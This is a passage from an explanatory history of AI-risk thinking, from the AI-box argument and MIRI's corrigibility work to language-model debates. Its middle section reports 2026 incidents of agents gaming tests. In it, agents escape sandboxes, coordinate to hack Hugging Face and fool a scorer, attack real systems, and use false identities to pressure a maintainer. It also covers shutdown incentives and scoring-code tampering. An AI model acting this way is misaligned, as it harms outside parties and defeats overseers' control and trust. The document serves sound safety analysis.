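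Knowing something about the listener may help too. In 2025, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which 900 people debated either another person or the language model GPT-4. In some debates the researchers told the debaters their opponent's age, sex, ethnicity, employment and political affiliation, according to Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating*. eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying'* reports that GPT-4 outperformed people in 64 per cent of debates, and that it was 81 per cent more likely to shift opinions when it tailored its arguments. These are probably the same result, because odds of 64 to 36 are about 80 per cent better than even. If so, the 64 per cent applies only to debates in which GPT-4 had the personal details. In 2002 Colin Hales doubted that a boxed machine could know its jailer well enough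 to win, but even a few personal details may help it.

Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment tested whether AI could also persuade people to give money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

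### From changing an opinion to opening the box

These participants had little reason to resist. Nobody had warned them that their partner might be dangerous, and giving away 20 pence broke no rules. A keeper would know what the machine might be trying to do and could lose a job, or much more, by giving in.

Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. That is a large effect for a short conversation, but more than half of the opponents did not change sides, whereas under the strong version of the confinement argument nearly any keeper would. Changing sides can also require only a small shift in opinion. Moving 13 points from 45 to 58 counts as a conversion, but the same shift would move a keeper who was firmly against release only from 5 to 18.

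The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with people from the three opinion experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is more reassuring about elections than about confinement, because a keeper could release the machine before the effect fades. It does suggest making keepers wait before acting on anything the machine has told them, though these results don't show whether a day would be long enough. Keepers could also limit how much the machine writes. That removed the AI's advantage over world-class debaters, but it would still leave the machine as persuasive as they are.

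The experiments make the weak version of the argument, that some keeper will eventually give in, more plausible than it was in 2002. A direct test of the strong version would have an AI make a specific request of people who had been paid well to refuse it and told exactly what to expect.

### Three sets of breaches

The largest breach of 2026 began with ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI gave the test to tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a "sandbox", an isolated virtual computer. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

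According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training began leaving messages for one another in May and reached the internet later that month. An internal team saw some of this, but the security incident responders did not learn how much it mattered. On 27 June an alert led staff to a test run in which agents were misusing the network. OpenAI admits in its technical report that the staff advised there was no need to stop the run. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July, and it disclosed the link publicly the next day.

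OpenAI asked outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July. Because there was too much material to read, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

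Accounts of the agents' motive differ slightly. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, as quoted in Zvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues have the better evidence, because they could see the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from what the agents did. In both accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on a test. They had misunderstood how OpenAI scored it, so the attack didn't improve their results.

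The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it had access. The title of Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) is misleading, since Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape.

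The three Claude models behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised a real company's systems and kept attacking them. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a harmful software package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that the internet it could see was fake, partly because the year shown on the computers was 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems. A newer internal model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

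The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published its *Incident Report* in August 2026. The report describes 122 runs of a security exercise. AISI had left the internet connected on purpose so that agents could download tools, and it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

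In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent had no instructions either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them. AISI could not be sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and found no evidence that the incident caused harm. The institute turned down interview requests from Scientific American, so these details come mainly from its own report.

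| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the testers intend the agents to have internet access? | No | No | Yes |
| How did the agents reach outsiders? | Through software flaws | Through a connection left open by mistake | Through the connection they had |
| Did an agent try to persuade a person? | One proposed emailing a dataset's owner, and another objected | None reported | Yes, without success |
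| Who discovered the breach? | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a later review | AISI's security team |

### Where the argument fits and where it fails

In his 2002 dialogue, Yudkowsky argued that the person guarding an AI was the weakness, however good the technical safeguards were. In the 2026 breaches, the technical safeguards failed and, as far as the reports show, no one agreed to let an AI out. Some safeguards failed very easily. Claude got into its targets by basic methods such as guessing weak passwords, so escaping and doing damage took much less than superintelligence.

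The confinement argument also depends on the machine trying to get out. The agents at OpenAI did try, but they did so to pass a test. Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals partly fits their behavior. OpenAI describes agents that stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. But some also ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help other agents. Omohundro's chess robot, which protects itself so that it can keep winning, would not do that.

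The premise that some message would persuade almost anyone had one real test, and the maintainer refused. One refusal is little evidence of what a much more intelligent machine could do. The case does show that people who think about confinement should worry about more than the official keepers, because the agent approached a stranger who did not know about the test and whose approval would have been useful to it.

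The best examples of successful persuasion in 2026 involved agents persuading other agents. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Wijk and colleagues also found "recruiters", which pressed agents near the end of their runs to sacrifice their own results. Some agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90 per cent quickly joined in.

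If AI systems are used to guard other AI systems because people cannot read the output fast enough, the guards need to have different weaknesses. Copies of the same model have nearly the same weaknesses, so a message that works on one may work on hundreds.

Nobody has tested the premise that a superintelligence could find the right message to persuade someone to release it, because none of these systems was close to superintelligent. For example, the agents at OpenAI interfered with one another's work, and Mythos 5 could not determine the current year.

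The remaining premise, that a machine is useless unless somebody reads what it writes, was half right. Making the agents useful did create openings, because OpenAI's agents needed a way to install software and AISI's needed to download tools. But these openings led to other computers, with no person in between to persuade. At OpenAI, the bigger problem was that nobody read the agents' messages to one another in time. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that the company in effect left its models unattended for days.

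The sheer number of agents made isolation harder too. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of 20,000 agents has only 1 chance in 10,000 of finding a way out, and that they search independently. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 0.86,

or 86 per cent. At OpenAI, an agent that found a way out could then tell the others. Yudkowsky's game had one AI player and one gatekeeper, so it gave no hint of this problem.

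Anthropic's incidents also bear on Chalmers's idea of confining AIs in a simulated world that they take for reality. Claude made the opposite mistake, attacking real companies because it thought they were part of a simulation. Developers who often put a model in realistic simulations may be teaching it to doubt that the real world is real.

None of this shows what would happen with the box proposed in 2002, a sealed computer with only a text channel. OpenAI's sandboxes shared a service that was connected to the internet, and AISI's agents were online from the start. Developers have seldom fully isolated the models they sell, because customers want the models to search the web and use other software. By 2026, sandboxes were mainly a precaution for testing, and even there testers had made exceptions for convenience.

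### Repairable failures or a warning

Some people who have studied the breaches see familiar security failures. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focuses on missed warnings and weak governance. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. An economist writing in Marginal Revolution's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the breach very serious but notes that people detected, contained and disclosed it, and that Hugging Face bore the cost of OpenAI's experiment. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and governments have long experience making companies pay for them.

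OpenAI's later tests give this view some support. In one evaluation based on ExploitGym, the company found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitoring would catch future incidents, because OpenAI improved its methods after studying this one.

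Others think the important fact is that nobody asked the agents to attack anyone. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genies in stories who grant wishes in ways the wisher never intended. A post on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, describes the Hugging Face incident as a perfect example of an AI trying to succeed at its task by unintended means. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning and might be the last. OpenAI also calls it a "warning shot". AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on alert people, with no technical barrier to stop a more capable agent.

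The two views are largely compatible, because a company can be to blame for leaving its agents unwatched even if the agents did something that nobody at the company wanted. Yudkowsky and his colleagues were right that isolation would be an unreliable substitute for a machine with safe goals, but they expected it to fail through persuasion. A laboratory that took its lessons from the AI-box games would have spent its money on choosing and training keepers. OpenAI would have gained more from better network controls and from someone with the authority to stop the test in June.

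The breaches also count against the expectation that developers would get only one chance. These agents were capable enough to do damage but too clumsy to avoid discovery, and their developers learned a great deal from them. How long developers will keep getting such chances depends on whether they can repair flaws faster than their agents find new ones. OpenAI's experience in July is not encouraging. On 5 July, it discovered that agents had taken over part of its research systems. It closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but by 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet.

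## From Friendly AI to alignment research, and whether the early framing fits trained models

The institute spent most of its first decade persuading people that a powerful AI would need the right goals. In 2013, the year it changed its name, it began full-time technical research and tried to turn the problem into questions that mathematicians and computer scientists could work on. Its researchers mostly imagined a machine designed around an explicit goal. Today's leading systems learn their behaviour from text and feedback, and nobody writes their goals in code, so it is unclear how much of the early work applies to them.

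### The technical agenda

The institute released its research plan in December 2014 with six supporting papers, according to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The plan was due to appear in a scholarly anthology in 2017 under a new title, and is now best known as Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. It covered how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, the topic listed first in Soares's *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (2015). It also covered how to specify good goals and how to make the agent help its programmers when they find mistakes.

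Much of the plan was about reliability. An AI that designs a more intelligent successor cannot predict everything the successor will do, or it would already be as intelligent. The institute called reasoning about such a successor "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and asked what could justify an agent in trusting it. An agent that accepts only mathematical proofs has trouble approving even an exact copy of itself, because a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

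Work on logical uncertainty began from a gap in Bayes' theorem. In its usual form, the theorem assumes that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no computer does. For example, the trillion-trillionth digit of pi is fixed, but a program that has not calculated it should presumably assign a probability of 1 in 10 to the statement that it is a 7. The institute asked for a general rule that would give sensible probabilities to such statements before anyone could check them.

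Researchers in decision theory asked which action is best, especially when other agents can predict the choice. Suppose two copies of a program run in separate rooms, and each can either keep £1 or have £3 sent to the other. If the program treats the other copy's choice as fixed, it will keep the £1, since that always leaves it £1 better off, and both copies end up with £1. If it assumes the other copy will reason exactly as it does, it will send the £3, and both end up with £3. An AI that other AIs can copy or inspect might face such choices often.

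A related topic was how an agent should model a world that contains the agent. Unlike a chess program's model of the board, a robot's model of the world has to include the computer it runs on.

Value learning dealt with the goals themselves. The critic Matthew Barnett quotes the central passage in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023). It describes a superintelligence that tries to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. Its operators wanted a cure "without doing anything bad", but nobody could write out everything that phrase covers. Nobody can write a rule for recognising cats in photographs either, yet programs learn to do it from examples. The agenda included the question of how an agent could learn its operators' intentions in a similar way and then act on them.

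### An off switch that the machine leaves alone

The agenda's third question produced its most influential paper. In *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), Yudkowsky and the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong joined the two writers of the agenda to ask whether a powerful agent could have no incentive to resist correction. They call an agent "corrigible" if it meets at least four conditions:

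1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about them.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it, including when it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

The paper rejects two simple ways of achieving this. One is to make the agent unsure of its goal, so that it keeps learning from people. Suppose programmers tell it to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, and expect to stop any alarming behaviour by expressing their dissatisfaction. The agent will try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain only about what satisfies them, not about whether to maximise their satisfaction.

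The other is to add penalties for deceiving people or blocking the off switch. An agent that still gains from misleading its programmers would then look for ways to do it that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues, who wanted a machine that never had that incentive, compare this to finding that a toaster design burns the bread and adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

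To make progress, the researchers narrowed the problem to a single shutdown button. They used the button as a simplified case, not a design for real machines, because shutdown is the crudest form of correction and the easiest to put into equations. In this version of the problem, the programmers have a first attempt at a goal, which may be wrong, and a separate score that rewards shutting down. They must combine the two so that the agent shuts down when the button is pressed but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press.

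Suppose the agent gets 10 points for finishing its task and 1 point for shutting down on command, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 5.5 points. If it can give up 2 points to block the button, it gets 8, so it has a motive to block it. The programmers can remove this motive with the compensation that Armstrong and his colleagues had considered for an oracle. Here the right bonus for shutting down is 10 − 1 = 9 points. The table shows what happens with no bonus, the right bonus and a bonus that is too large, if the agent can also give up 1 point to get the button pressed.

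| Bonus for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Get the button pressed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.5 | 8 | 0 | It guards its off switch |
| 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 | It leaves the switch alone |
| 12 | 11.5 | 8 | 12 | It seeks shutdown |

An agent that wants to be shut down but cannot reach its own off switch has a reason to do something terrible so that its programmers will press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) argues that this danger is less serious than it looks and that designers should consider building such agents. If one escaped human control and reached its off switch, it would shut itself down, which would also warn people that their controls had failed. But to get any work out of the agent, its designers have to keep the switch out of reach until it has finished, and during that time it has a motive to provoke them into shutting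 it down.

### What indifference leaves unsolved

With the right bonus, the agent obeys the button and will not give up any points to change the chance that someone presses it or to make sure that shutdown works. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that runs a construction site and writes the software for the heavy machinery. Suppose the agent scores 10 for the task and 1 for shutdown if the software includes an emergency stop. Leaving out the stop saves a little time and raises the task score to 10.01, but if someone then presses the button, the machinery keeps running and the shutdown score is −1,000. The bonus automatically rises to 1,010.01 to keep the agent indifferent, so the agent expects 10.01 points whether or not someone presses the button. It would expect only 10 with the emergency stop, so it leaves the stop out.

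The agent may also press the button to avoid bad news. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, which is worth 10, and the bonus would give the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button. The agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 instead of 5. A powerful agent might take wild gambles, expecting to shut itself down whenever it lost.

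Armstrong's own version of the method avoids the construction-site problem but makes the agent behave as if it held false beliefs, so it accepts bad bets. All these versions also assume that somebody can define "shut down". For example, an agent halfway through putting up a building could endanger people nearby if it stopped every crane at once, but if it took the building down first, part of it would have to keep running for days.

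The paper concludes that even this small problem is wide open and that its equations will probably look nothing like an eventual solution. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a later introduction to the paper, points out that the results follow directly from maximising expected utility and need no exotic assumptions about agents. That makes them hard to dispute for a machine that does maximise expected utility, but a language model is not obviously such a machine. Developers cannot add 9 points to a model's score for shutting down, because no one has found such a score inside a model. They can reward a model during training for stopping when told, but must then test it to find out what it has learned.

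### The word "alignment"

*Corrigibility* claims to introduce the notion of corrigibility, not the term "alignment problem", for which it sometimes gets credit. It does use "aligned" in the modern sense, for a system whose motivations match its programmers'. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) dates the paper's first release to October 2014. Two months later, the institute used "aligning" in the original title of its agenda, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". The computer scientist Stuart Russell was also writing about aligning machines with human values around that time, so it is doubtful that the paper was first to use even the word "aligned" in this sense.

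The problem is certainly older than the paper. The foundation Open Philanthropy credits the institute with publicising and sharpening what it calls the value alignment problem, and knew of detailed public writing on it by the institute dating from as early as 2001. Yudkowsky was then calling it Friendly AI. The term "alignment" suited researchers who disliked how "Friendly AI" sounded like science fiction. It was also more practical, because people could ask how well aligned an existing system was without imagining a superintelligence.

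### What outside reviewers thought

The most thorough outside review took place in 2016, when the institute asked Open Philanthropy for money. Open Philanthropy examined five recent results that the institute considered among its best. Technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei assessed them. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed some of the papers, and Open Philanthropy staff member Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

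Reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one called a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar an achievement that few computer scientists could match. Taken together, the results looked like what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers also agreed strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. All the leading AI systems now use deep learning, so the case in which they expected the agenda to help least seems to have come about.

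This review has limits as evidence. At the foundation's request, the sample favoured newer staff. The institute had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the work. Of the advisers, Christiano had thought about these questions longest and tended to be the most optimistic.

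Open Philanthropy considered giving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) $1.5 million a year but decided to give $500,000, which was still the largest grant the institute had received, according to MIRI (2016). Part of the money was to reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem early. The foundation also thought MIRI had sometimes hurt its own cause by writing about alignment in ways that made mainstream researchers dismiss the subject or fear being associated with it.

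A year later Open Philanthropy (2017) gave the institute $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year. The main reason was a review by an outstanding machine learning researcher, whom the foundation did not name. The reviewer was very impressed by the institute's work on "logical induction", a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with more computation. The foundation had also funded several other groups by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical, but it now thought the research had a small chance of being extremely valuable. That is a reasonable case for funding an unusual project but a weak one for believing its conclusions. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years, seeing much the same pros and cons.

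### Starting from machine learning

Other researchers began with the systems they already had. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei, Olah and four colleagues published in June 2016, describes accidents that learning systems might cause and that researchers could already study. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might cover its camera. The paper calls this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the system's designers did not intend. Yudkowsky had described a similar problem with his reward button, but a researcher can reproduce the robot's mistake in a simulation, change the reward and try again.

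All four advisers who judged the institute's work for Open Philanthropy had helped write this paper. They were well qualified to compare the two approaches, but they had already chosen one of them.

The two approaches had some common ground. In May 2016 the institute announced its own machine learning agenda, to run alongside its 2014 plan. It saw a fair amount of overlap between these two agendas and *Concrete Problems*, and planned to pursue several lines of work at once in case some proved impossible. One line, which continued the work on corrigibility, aimed to remove a system's incentives to treat its operators as opponents. *Agent foundations*, a page on the personal wiki Issawiki, reports that the institute dropped the new agenda when Jessica Taylor and a colleague left.

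### Whether language models proved the early writers wrong

Language models such as GPT-4 can discuss an ethical dilemma sensibly and usually do what a person means even when the request is badly worded. Much of the argument over whether the early writers expected this concerns a story in Yudkowsky's 2007 post *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*.

Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to argue that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A man in a wheelchair wants to save his mother from a burning building. He has an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. It does not understand English, so he gives it a photograph of her and tells it to increase her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The device also has a Regret Button and strongly avoids any future in which its owner presses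 it, but a burning beam kills him before he can. The button fails in the same way as the off switch in the first row of the table.

Barnett thinks that GPT-4 should have made the institute's researchers more optimistic. He accepts that they never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values, and that they always thought it would be hard to make one care about those values. But he argues that they also described a separate difficulty, which was producing a function that rates any outcome with roughly the judgement of an ordinary person and that people could build into a machine. An AI that understands human values does not by itself give people such a function, because it might lie or withhold its judgement. GPT-4 comes close to providing one, since anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a reasonable answer.

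Barnett has good evidence that the institute treated this as a real obstacle. In a 2016 paper on value learning, Soares wrote, "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In a 2017 talk, he used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. "I claim that as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic," he said, explaining that the broom's goal left out many other things Mickey cared about. Barnett does not expect near-future AI systems to fail badly at tasks like this one.

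Yudkowsky rejects how critics use his story. In May 2024 he added a preface pointing out that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI. In a longer comment, he says that if anyone had asked him in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict what people would want done about the fire, he would have answered "OBVIOUSLY yes". The story was about how much information a machine's preferences have to contain, which he illustrates with 13,333 bits, or about 300 words of plain text. He took no position in it on how hard it would be to put that information into the preferences, and the story is compatible with people doing so by typing in 13,333 yes-or-no answers. Predicting what people want requires the information only in the machine's beliefs, and he sees no reason to think that it will therefore get into a superintelligence's preferences.

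The early texts support him. The value learning passage in the institute's agenda says that it is not enough to build a system "intelligent enough to figure out the intended goals". People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made a similar point in a 2013 essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Barnett, however, reads the essay as describing a genie that cares a great deal about the goal its programmers wrote, but they wrote the wrong one. If that reading is right, the essay also treats writing the right goal as a hard part of the problem.

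Yudkowsky is right that he never predicted that superintelligent machines would be ignorant of what people want, but Barnett is also right that the institute often illustrated the danger with machines that took badly specified goals literally, and that chatbots seldom behave like that. Bensinger concedes that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science. Critics also cite a 2010 exchange in which Yudkowsky applauded a reader for writing that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". The reader was talking about how quickly one ability would follow the other, so the remark is poor evidence about alignment. It does suggest that neither the reader nor Yudkowsky expected a long period in which machines understood English but could not take over the world.

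One reply to Yudkowsky's comment describes an old paradox. A machine has to understand human values before it can care about them, but a machine clever enough to understand them might already be clever enough to kill everyone if it did not care. The most important change is that language models understood a great deal while they were still weak, so their developers can train them towards human values and check the results. Nobody could do that with the sudden superintelligence that Yudkowsky imagined. The same reply warns that a model might meet its training target by caring, by deceiving its trainers or in some other way.

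Another weakness of Barnett's proposal is that a function that judges ordinary outcomes as well as a person may still misjudge strange ones, such as Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces. GPT-4's good answers do not rule this out. Barnett thinks it unfair to demand better than human judgement, since the 2007 essay referred only to the judgements that "you would make". But people rarely have to judge plans that a much more intelligent machine has chosen to appeal to them.

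### Training values into a model

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two AI researchers, go further than Barnett. Their essay *AI is easy to control* argues that instilling human values in AI systems will be easy, and it puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent, as *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* reports. Pope had earlier estimated the chance of "doom" at about 5 per cent in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, where he also argued that the way people acquire values is "not that complex" and that developers might guide a similar process in machines.

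Their optimism depends on how developers train AI. Developers can see and change every number inside a neural network, and each training step adjusts those numbers towards behaviour that earns a better score. Parents and employers have no such access to anyone's brain. Belrose says the argument applies even if future systems don't resemble language models, as long as developers use this kind of training to align them.

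In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, Soares answers that having all the numbers is very different from understanding what they do. He agrees that access to them is a reason for hope, but thinks research into what happens inside neural networks is moving too slowly. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* objects that human feedback trains a system to produce answers that make people click the approval button. A clever system could do this even if those people would not approve of the system itself if they understood it.

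Researchers have begun to see this gap between the score and the intention in trained models. In June 2025 METR reported that recent models were cheating on its programming tests, for instance by tampering with the scoring code. The models could state that users did not want this, and they rejected such methods when asked. This counts against Barnett's claim that models generally do what people intend. It is also a small example of what Yudkowsky's side had predicted, since the models cheated even though they could recognize what users wanted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also trying to fool an automatic scorer.

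The evidence on deception is similar, but there is less of it. The agent that used false identities in the UK AI Security Institute's tests deceived a stranger to further its task. The early writers worried more about a machine that deceives its own programmers for years to protect a hidden goal. Neither the cheating nor the use of false identities shows that these models have such a goal.

Pope and Belrose can point to other results from 2026, such as the Anthropic model that stopped its attack and the much safer behaviour of OpenAI's models under ChatGPT's instructions and software. Developers can evidently change this behaviour a great deal. But a model whose behaviour depends so heavily on its instructions has not clearly acquired a stable concern for what people want. Training that rewards high scores may also make it more likely to cheat again.

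The four conditions for corrigibility have remained more useful than the equations, because developers can test a trained model against them without knowing how it represents its goals. Under the third condition, for example, an agent should tell its programmers about a broken safety measure. When OpenAI's agents found holes in their sandbox that summer, many of them told other agents about the holes.

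## How the argument reached a wide public

Hardly anyone outside the field read the institute's papers on corrigibility or logical uncertainty. The public heard the warning that prompted them through *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and through a few of its rich and famous readers and the founders of the companies that now build the most capable AI systems. Most people began to take the warning seriously only after they had used a chatbot.

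### A curiosity for the press

Before 2014, journalists who noticed the institute mostly treated it as a Californian oddity. The San Francisco Chronicle described the first Singularity Summit in 2006 as a coming-out party for transhumanism. In 2011 NPR reported on the institute, which then worked out of four apartments in Berkeley. The science writer John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky on video in 2008 and later admitted that it hadn't gone well. Introducing another interview for Scientific American, Horgan gave two examples of smart people who believe things he finds preposterous: Yudkowsky and a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead.

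In 2015, a year after *Superintelligence* was published, the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists expecting to hear about malaria nets, but most people wanted to talk about AI. He wrote in Vox that a movement that could help the world's poorest people was being distracted by a technology that didn't exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews now says he was obviously wrong. He had assumed that if the danger were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements about it and insurers would be preparing for it. That rule of thumb was sensible, but it failed because most computer scientists hadn't foreseen the progress of deep learning either. He concedes only that the people he met were right to expect AI to matter enormously, and many of them disagreed with one another about how dangerous it was.

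*Timeline of AI safety* dates the subject's move into the mainstream from 2013, when the field began to separate from transhumanism.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. His work had overlapped with Yudkowsky's for years. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford sponsored Overcoming Bias, he co-edited the book that contained Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, and the two co-wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI.

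Bostrom thanks Yudkowsky in the acknowledgements and draws on him in the text. He borrows the point that people put the village idiot at one end of the scale of intelligence and Einstein at the other, though on a scale of all possible minds the two would be almost in the same place. An AI could therefore seem to leap from idiot to genius after only a small advance. Bostrom also discusses coherent extrapolated volition at length.

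Other parts of the book were Bostrom's own, including his 2012 work on orthogonality and instrumental convergence. He added the term "treacherous turn" for an AI that behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong enough. He also sorted safety methods into those that limit what a system can do and those that shape its goals. Most of all, he made the argument respectable, because readers could cite a well-referenced, carefully hedged Oxford University Press book instead of posts on the SL4 mailing list.

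In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who then ran a programme for technology startups, praised it in two blog posts in early 2015. He wrote there that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, as quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Altman thanked several people for reading his drafts, including Dario Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director.

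But the book did not prompt all the famous warnings. Musk had been worried since about 2012, for reasons related to DeepMind. In May 2014, two months before the book came out, the physicist Stephen Hawking, two other physicists and Stuart Russell wrote a newspaper article about the danger. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few small nonprofits was studying the problem, and they named four, including the institute. That December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and newspapers around the world repeated his warning.

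### Puerto Rico and the first open letter

The physicist Max Tegmark, one of Hawking's co-writers, had just founded the Future of Life Institute with several others, including Jaan Tallinn, who was already a donor to Yudkowsky's institute. In January 2015 the new organisation held a conference in Puerto Rico that was closed to reporters. Computer science professors and researchers from AI companies spent several days there with Bostrom's colleagues and staff from Yudkowsky's institute, whom many of them had previously ignored.

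Thousands of people, including Hawking, Musk, Russell and DeepMind's founders, signed an open letter released with the conference. The letter called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction, so people could sign it whatever they thought about superintelligence. A longer list of research topics accompanied it. Most were problems such as the legal liability of self-driving cars, but the list also covered the possibility of an intelligence explosion and cited the institute's papers.

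Musk gave $10 million for this research. The first grants, made that summer, divided about $7 million among 37 projects. The institute received $250,000, less than 4 per cent, and much of the rest went to university researchers. The Rationalists had helped put the subject on the agenda, but they did not control how it developed afterwards.

### The link to the laboratories

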